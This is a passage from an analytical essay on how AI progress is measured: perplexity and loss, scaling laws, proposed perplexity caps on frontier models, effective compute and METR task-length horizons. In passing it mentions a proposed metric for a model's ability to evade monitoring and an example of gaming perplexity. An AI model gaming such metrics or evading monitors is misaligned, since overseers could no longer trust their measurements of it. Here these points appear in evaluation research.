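Lewis argues that ratings suit games because being good at a game is almost the same thing as winning it. Most useful work has no opponent. A model that outscores another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Odds reflect how reliable an advantage is as well as how large it is, so a sprinter can win every race by a hundredth of a second while running only about 0.1 percent faster. Item response theory has the same problem, because it in effect treats each task as an opponent.

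Some activities outside games are also contests, such as bidding for a contract or defending a computer network against attackers. In these, the odds of beating a particular rival are close to what people care about. But if attackers and defenders improve at the same pace, the odds stay the same, however capable both become.

The singularity hypothesis is about machines that design better machines, and most of that work has no opponent. If judges prefer a new model's research to its predecessor's nine times out of ten, the new model is 382 Elo points ahead and its Bradley-Terry strength is nine times as great. We can't infer from either number whether the new model will take a year or a month to design its successor.

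## Training loss, perplexity and effective compute

A language model's training loss doesn't depend on an opponent or a panel of voters, and it has a real unit. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. This is 0.69 if p was one half, 2.30 if p was one tenth, and 0 if the model was certain and right. The average over many tokens is the loss in nats per token. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

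Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Loss also measures the length of compressed text. Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s implies that any predictor can be used to compress text, and that the compressed text takes up about as many bits as the predictor's total loss. At 3 bits per token, a million tokens fit into about 3 million bits. Length has a true zero, so loss has a ratio scale, and a 10 percent fall in nats is also a 10 percent fall in bits.

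Unlike the percentage change in loss, the percentage change in perplexity depends on the unit of text. Suppose that a token is four bytes long on average, and that a model's perplexity per token falls from 10 to 8, a cut of 20 percent. Perplexity per byte is the fourth root of perplexity per token, so it falls from 1.78 to 1.68, a cut of 5 percent. The loss falls by 10 percent in either unit. Changing the unit raises perplexity to a power, which is a permissible transformation on a log-interval scale.

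### Three descriptions of one scaling law

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers train models with more computation. A common form of this scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation because text is partly unpredictable. No model can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character. The rest of the loss, L − E, is reducible.

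The table uses invented values of 1.7 nats for E, 1 for A and 0.097 for α. Since 10^(−0.097) is 0.80, each tenfold increase in compute removes 20 percent of the reducible loss. The developer increases compute tenfold every year.

| Year | Compute | Loss | Fall in loss | Reducible loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.70 | – | 1.00 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 12.2 |
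| 2 | 100 | 2.34 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.21 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.11 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2.03 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 7.6 |

Progress is slowing if measured by loss, because loss falls by less each year, but it is steady if measured by reducible loss, which falls 20 percent a year. The reciprocal of reducible loss grows exponentially at 25 percent a year, while compute grows exponentially at 900 percent a year.

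The steady 20 percent depends on the value of E, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve to infinite compute. In 2022 a team at DeepMind put it at 1.69 nats per token for its own text, and a later refit of the same data gave 1.82. If an analyst of the table wrongly took E to be 1.9, the yearly cuts in reducible loss would grow from 25 to 39 percent, and progress would seem to accelerate. With an E of 1.5, the cuts would shrink from 17 to 13 percent. Although loss has a true zero, reducible loss is measured from an estimate of E, and a small error in that estimate can change whether progress looks steady, accelerating or slowing.

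### From predicting text to doing things

A small fall in average loss can accompany a large gain in skill, because most tokens don't require much skill to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a piece of arithmetic right. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 10 to 90 percent has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

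How suddenly a skill seems to appear also depends on how people score it. In 2022 several researchers described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rules produced much of the suddenness. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that number raised to the power of 20.

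| Loss per token of the answer | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 14% |

On a hundred questions, the first three of these five models would probably get almost none right, the fourth a couple, and the fifth about fourteen, even though the loss falls by the same amount at every step. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One was all-or-nothing matching, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct multiple-choice option highest.

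In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text from the same source. Models with the same loss did equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, though, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so the scoring rule can't explain every threshold.

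An all-or-nothing score is also reasonable, since one wrong character can stop a program from running and one false step invalidates a proof. Anyone who wants working programs has good reason to care about the right-hand column of the table. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp rise in that column needn't come from a sharp change in the model, but this doesn't settle which column should count as the measure of the model's ability.

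### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In late 2026, loss became a candidate measure for regulating the pace of AI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki asks developers to adopt perplexity as a shared metric. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they understood their models and could monitor them better.

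On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their proposal did not specify where the first limit should be or who would check it. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

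Loss is a better scale than IQ in at least one respect, since it has a true zero. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has also held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on loss would cover gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such gains.

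OpenAI published the losses, also called log-perplexities, of 13 of its models on held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

It is hard to infer differences in ability from these numbers. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, and the fall from 0.76 to the middle of OpenAI's next window would be 0.07, but nobody knows whether the two steps are similar in any other way. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

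The plotted losses may not be comparable between models either. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* notes that changing the vocabulary, the set of tokens into which a model divides text, can by itself lower perplexity. OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. If a new vocabulary encodes the same text in 10 percent fewer tokens, the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.91 per token would become 1.01 without any change in the quality of the predictions. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this.

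### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that one can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

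oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's three objections to a limit based on loss. It misses gains from reinforcement learning. A company can move the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. And a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan's evidence for the first objection compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI.

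| Model | Loss (approximate) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 AECI points ahead of GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the AECI. Changing the spacing of either scale couldn't remove that disagreement, because the two scales rank the models in opposite orders. Loss therefore doesn't reliably rank the models that people use, though it may rank models well at the end of pretraining.

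In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that about 52 percent of the progress in the best open models would continue under a limit, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose developers had published the underlying base models. A linear formula based on base-model loss and release date explained 90 percent of the variation in their ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

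Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. It may well not, because a company that had reached the cap would put its money and researchers into everything the cap left out, which the companies in the sample had no special reason to do. Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how to game the metric. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is.

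Kaplan wants developers to combine several metrics. According to oaoage, these would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly for years and then quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time through reasoning and other training after pretraining.

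A sudden break in speed depends less on the choice of scale than gradual acceleration does. Loss is at the same level just before and just after the break, so a smooth rescaling multiplies both speeds by the same factor, and the speed after the break is still seven times the speed before it. This holds for reducible loss, whatever the value of E, and for perplexity. The ratio between speeds measured farther from the break does depend on the scale.

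This also allows a test of whether loss and capability are the same thing on different scales. If capability were a smooth function of loss, its curve would have a sevenfold break at the same date. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. Compatibly with this, OpenAI's own essay says that reasoning in text doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news. So loss could improve suddenly while the indices rose steadily, or the reverse, as happened between GPT-4o and o3.

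The break may also be a one-time recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat, which seems fair. If it is true, the steep line would flatten when the backlog ran out.

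Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Newer models may train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's measurements are some evidence against this, since the results for open models hardly changed when Ivanov calculated perplexity on web text instead. But those were other companies' models, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out data set is small.

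### How algorithms become compute

Effective compute is an attempt to measure hardware and ideas on a single scale. A model's effective compute is the amount of compute a fixed reference method would need to match its performance. In the table of the scaling law, the reference method needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss of 2.34. If a new method reaches the same loss with 10 units, the resulting model has an effective compute of 100 units, and the method has a compute multiplier of 10.

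In general, one measures the new model's loss L, solves the reference method's scaling law for the compute that would give the same loss,

C* = (A/(L − E))^(1/α),

and divides C* by the compute C that the new model actually used. With a fixed reference method, effective compute has a ratio scale. Zero means no computation, and "twice as much" means that the reference method would need twice as many operations.

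Ho and colleagues measured performance with the ECI instead of loss. They used capability scores and data on training compute to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of about 24- to 30-fold a year, which looks much faster than a steady rise in ECI points.

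That multiplication assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It does if the new method changes only A. With A reduced by 20 percent and everything else equal, the multiplier in the example is 10 whether the model is small or huge. But suppose that the new method has a different exponent, α', and the same A and E. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives

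multiplier = C^(α'/α − 1).

If α' is 1.2 times α, the multiplier is C^0.2. The new method has no advantage at 1 unit of compute, a tenfold advantage at 100,000 units and a hundredfold advantage at 10 billion. The amount of compute it saves can therefore only be stated for a particular scale.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that this had happened in practice. An earlier estimate put the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together with results from other studies, these experiments accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which has a better exponent. By extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a gain of 6,930-fold. Efficiency in training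 small models had therefore improved much more slowly than the 22,000-fold estimate implied.

The measured gain also depends on what counts as equal performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The models had learned from different texts, so Patel and Han couldn't compare them by loss on a fixed text and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain, from which Patel and Han conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model design. But the two gains multiply, so their contributions add up only when counted in doublings. Data then contributed 3.6 doublings and model design 1.9, a ratio of 1.9.

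| Estimate | Condition | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | small models | less than 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | extrapolated to large models | 2.2-fold |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 10^19 operations, ten easy benchmarks | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models, equal ECI | 6-fold |

The yearly figures for Gundlach and colleagues and for Patel and Han spread the total gains evenly over the period. The figure for Patel and Han also relies on the assumption that the gains from data and models multiply. Their largest runs used about two million times less compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so their result and the sixfold figure need not conflict.

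The estimate also depends on which models are included. The figure in the title of the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is ten times that of Ho and colleagues. A commenter objects that the result comes mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next model to reach the same level then looks like a huge advance in efficiency. The commenter accepts that this drop in required compute is real, but wants to separate it from progress among the most efficient developers.

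### Ten times the compute

Even with perfect data, the growth rate of effective compute depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer keeps using a new method, which has a better exponent than the old one, and increases compute tenfold a year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year if the new method is the reference, but by 10^1.2, or nearly 16-fold, if the old one is. An analyst using the old reference would report algorithmic progress of 58 percent a year, even though the developer's method had not changed.

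Switching between the two references raises effective compute to a power, so unless everyone agrees on the reference, effective compute has only a log-interval scale. Its percentage growth rate depends on which reference is chosen, but whether that rate is rising or falling does not, as long as both methods follow scaling laws of this form with the same irreducible loss. A reference is therefore needed to say that effective compute is growing 30-fold a year, but not to say that its relative growth rate has doubled.

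The growth rate of effective compute is still a growth rate of inputs, like that of a transistor count. In the invented example, ten times the effective compute removes 20 percent of the reducible loss. In the chess data of Thompson and colleagues, ten times the computing power corresponded to a gain of about 240 Elo points. If ability were defined as proportional to effective compute, it would grow 24- to 30-fold a year. Under that definition, a company that spent ten times as much on an unchanged method would have made its AI ten times as able, even if its users could hardly tell the difference.

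## The length of tasks an AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of task it can complete, in human working time, whereas effective compute measures the inputs to the model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length because AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

### From stopwatch to horizon

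METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The agent's speed doesn't affect the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

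METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, 2^(α/β). At 80 percent the odds are four to one, so the 80 percent horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

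Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50 percent horizon is one hour. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. The agent completes 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. This ratio is realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

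If β is the same for every agent, the ratio between the two horizons is constant, so both must grow at the same rate. METR's main method gives each agent its own β. Fithian and Drew Nguyen find that a shared β predicts held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, which supports talking about a single growth rate.

### Seven months, then less than four

Kwa and colleagues put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

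In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and the equivalent growth per year. In both columns, the top row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
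| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, but the growth rate since 2024 is 17-fold a year on the new tasks and 10-fold on the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, so the curve starts lower, ends higher and is steeper.

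METR also had trouble finding long enough tasks. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal also reports that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is growth of about tenfold a year.

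The same update covered tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Another was to score philosophical arguments, where the models did worse than humans. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

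### Is this the ratio scale that growth claims need?

Time has a true zero, as a ratio scale requires. Fithian and Nguyen define the 50 percent horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to one half. This definition requires only that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. That is an advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose distances depend on an assumed link function. With enough tasks of every length, one could find the horizon by counting successes, so the logistic curve is needed only where tasks are scarce. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend is a real finding about these tasks.

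The horizon depends on whom METR timed. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's codebase. If METR had timed people who were ten times faster on every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long but the doubling time would be the same, as if only the unit of measurement had changed.

The doubling time would change if the advantage varied with the length of the task. Suppose METR's contractors for the long tasks were better than its contractors for the short ones, so that the times for long tasks are too low. If correcting for this raised every time to the power of 1.2, a doubling time of seven months would become 5.8 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) identifies this as the only bias that could change the doubling time and that outsiders can't test without more data from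 METR. The other checks gave little reason to doubt the growth rate. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

A horizon has a fairly definite growth rate, given a set of tasks and a group of people. It is harder to derive the growth rate of ability from it. Durations have a ratio scale because they add. An hour of work followed by another hour makes two hours. But METR doesn't add tasks this way. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a complex system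 where each repair exposes another fault. This rule is sensible, but it means that a 40-hour task isn't forty one-hour tasks joined together, so the fact that it takes forty times as long is no reason to call it forty times as hard.

The results on METR's older tasks suggest that longer tasks aren't always much harder for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so Fithian and Nguyen think that a rise in the horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may be quite a small step.

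### Harder tasks take people exponentially longer

Lewis argues that the exponential may come from the yardstick. The proposal is that the time a person needs for a task is roughly

t = 10^(difficulty − ability).

A task one unit harder takes anyone ten times as long, and a person one unit more able needs a tenth of the time. Lewis could answer a multiplication question much faster than a child who has to work it out, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly. If the best AI handles tasks half a unit harder each year, its horizon grows 3.2-fold a year, close to METR's long-run trend. The difficulty the AI can handle rises by a constant amount each year, but its horizon grows exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty.

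Decent evidence supports the formula. Psychologists find that the logarithms of response times, from split-second reactions to whole untimed tests, roughly follow a bell curve. They also commonly model completion time as an exponential of difficulty minus ability. METR's repeated timings of the same task vary in a similar way.

Lewis also finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain share of tasks that a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 percentage points. So the same results give a nearly linear chart of scores and an exponential chart of horizons. This is partly because METR spread the task lengths over many doublings. If the lengths had been evenly spaced in minutes, most tasks would have been very long, and the score would have risen roughly in proportion to the horizon. The line relating the score to the logarithm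 of the horizon bends a little where the easiest set of tasks gives way to a harder one, which is one reason Lewis doubts the apparent change of trend in 2024.

The argument's weak point is that difficulty has no natural scale. In the formula, one unit of difficulty is whatever multiplies people's time by ten. We could instead define D as 10^difficulty and A as 10^ability, and write t = D/A. The predictions are identical, but time is now proportional to difficulty, and an AI with a steadily doubling horizon is mastering exponentially harder tasks. Conjoint measurement leaves open the same choice between sums and products. Lewis accepts that both versions fit the numbers and calls the choice a matter of interpretative taste. The argument therefore doesn't prove that AI progress is really linear, but it removes the main reason for thinking that it must be exponential, which was that minutes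 are a natural unit.

Lewis also argues that if ability is proportional to the horizon in minutes, a single model update added more than all earlier progress in computing, from the first computers to language models and reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Adding a constant or changing the unit wouldn't change which gap is larger. The update looks much more ordinary when counted in doublings. The horizon doubled about 6.2 times from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5, and 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

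The measurement for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because the model could do nearly all of the test's tasks. On the 80 percent horizon, its gain was only 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But Lewis gives other examples, such as the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, which exceeds all earlier progress on both horizons and has narrower error bars.

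Any quantity that doubles gains as much as it had gained in its whole history. This seems normal for a bank balance but absurd for AI, because people have independent impressions of how big each AI advance was. Those impressions could be wrong, and Lewis considers the possibility that they are compressed, as our hearing compresses loudness. But then our impressions of the differences in people's abilities must be compressed too. A child who grows up to be a mathematician would have become many orders of magnitude better at mathematics, and an AI a thousand times better than the average expert could still be far behind the best one. Lewis illustrates this by asking how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

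### A half-life for AI agents

A simple model of failure shows how the horizon could explode while the agent improves slowly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The longer the task, the more steps there are. If the chance of a fatal error is λ for each minute of human working time, the chance S of still being on course falls at the rate

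S' = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt).

Setting S to one half gives a 50 percent horizon of ln 2/λ. This is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, but measured in the time a person would need to do the task. The 80 percent horizon is ln 1.25/λ, a bit less than a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about one seventieth as long.

Now let λ fall by 0.001 every year, starting from 0.010.

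| Year | Fatal errors per minute (λ) | 50% horizon in minutes | Chance of finishing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 69 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 87 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.006 | 116 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.004 | 173 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.002 | 347 | 89% |
| 9 | 0.001 | 693 | 94% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The error rate λ falls linearly, and success on one-hour tasks rises by about three to six points a year. Meanwhile the horizon grows hyperbolically, by 11 percent in the first year and 100 percent in the ninth, and becomes infinite in the tenth. Someone who saw only the horizon might conclude that an intelligence explosion was under way. For the horizon to grow exponentially, λ has to fall by a constant percentage each year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the error rate halves every seven months, and each halving removes fewer errors than the one before.

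An agent has an infinite horizon on a set of tasks if its success rate doesn't fall below the chosen level as the tasks get longer. This doesn't require infinite ability. A careful clerk who catches every slip before it does damage could have an infinite horizon for bookkeeping yet be unable to prove a theorem. The agent needn't be reliable either. If it completes 60 percent of tasks whatever their length, its 50 percent horizon is infinite, but it doesn't reach 80 percent at any length.

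Ord no longer assumes a constant error rate. Later analyses replaced the exponential with a Weibull curve, S = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that one analysis found a κ of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fits the horizons better. A constant rate makes the 50 percent horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80 percent one, while a κ of 0.7 makes it five times as long, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

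*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the data can't show that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes later on, because differences between tasks produce the same falling error rate. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant error rate of 0.010 per minute and half have a constant rate of 0.001. The average starts at 0.0055. After 300 minutes, nearly all attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, and the average among the surviving attempts is 0.0016. METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

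The explosive row of the table doesn't depend on a constant error rate. If κ stays fixed, the 50 percent horizon is still proportional to s, so it becomes infinite at a finite date if 1/s falls steadily to zero. Nobody has shown that real error rates fall in equal steps, and METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. But the example shows that a hyperbolic horizon would be poor evidence of hyperbolic growth in ability.

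### Horizons on real work

METR has repeatedly warned against reading the horizon as a general measure. It is not how long an agent can work on its own. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job. It doesn't even mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day, because the people METR times are more like new hires who don't know the project. Most real work also depends on other people and has no automatic score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their success dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

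OpenAI and Google have now published figures from their own work. OpenAI's are in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how coding agents affect its research, and Google's are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares both with an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80 percent success, for the best model in September 2026. The METR estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

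Those ratios overstate the difference between benchmarks and work, because they compare the best model anywhere with the models each company was using. When Naam uses comparable models on both sides, the ratios are 33 and 41. The METR figures are also extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they are well above 16 hours, the longest time that METR considered reliable on its older tasks. If the companies count the time their own staff would need, part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. Someone who knows the code might finish in 12 minutes a task that would take a contractor two hours.

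The choice of 80 percent matters a lot too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take two to four hours. If this is the same kind of work, the 50 percent horizon is probably around two hours, or ten times the 80 percent horizon. On METR's original tasks the ratio was between four and six. A more varied mix of tasks should produce a wider ratio, and the agents' success rate does vary widely by task. They succeed on 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

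One objection that Naam considers concerns impossible tasks, and a small share of them can greatly shorten an agent's horizon. If 15 percent of the tasks given to the agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 were impossible, its 50 percent horizon would fall from 60 minutes to 40, and its 80 percent horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about two and a half. If more than a fifth were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon.

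A gap of this kind changes the level of the horizon but not its growth rate, as long as the share of impossible tasks stays the same. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more for growth. At METR's latest rate, horizons would slightly more than double between June and October 2026, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly. This finding covers one company over a few months, at a level of reliability where small changes in the mix of tasks can change the result a lot. METR's comparison across domains suggests otherwise, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels, although it too relied mostly on benchmarks. If Naam's finding holds over a longer period, the horizon will have a longer doubling time for the work of building AI, which the singularity hypothesis is about, than for tasks that a program can score.

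## Economic output as a measure of machine intelligence

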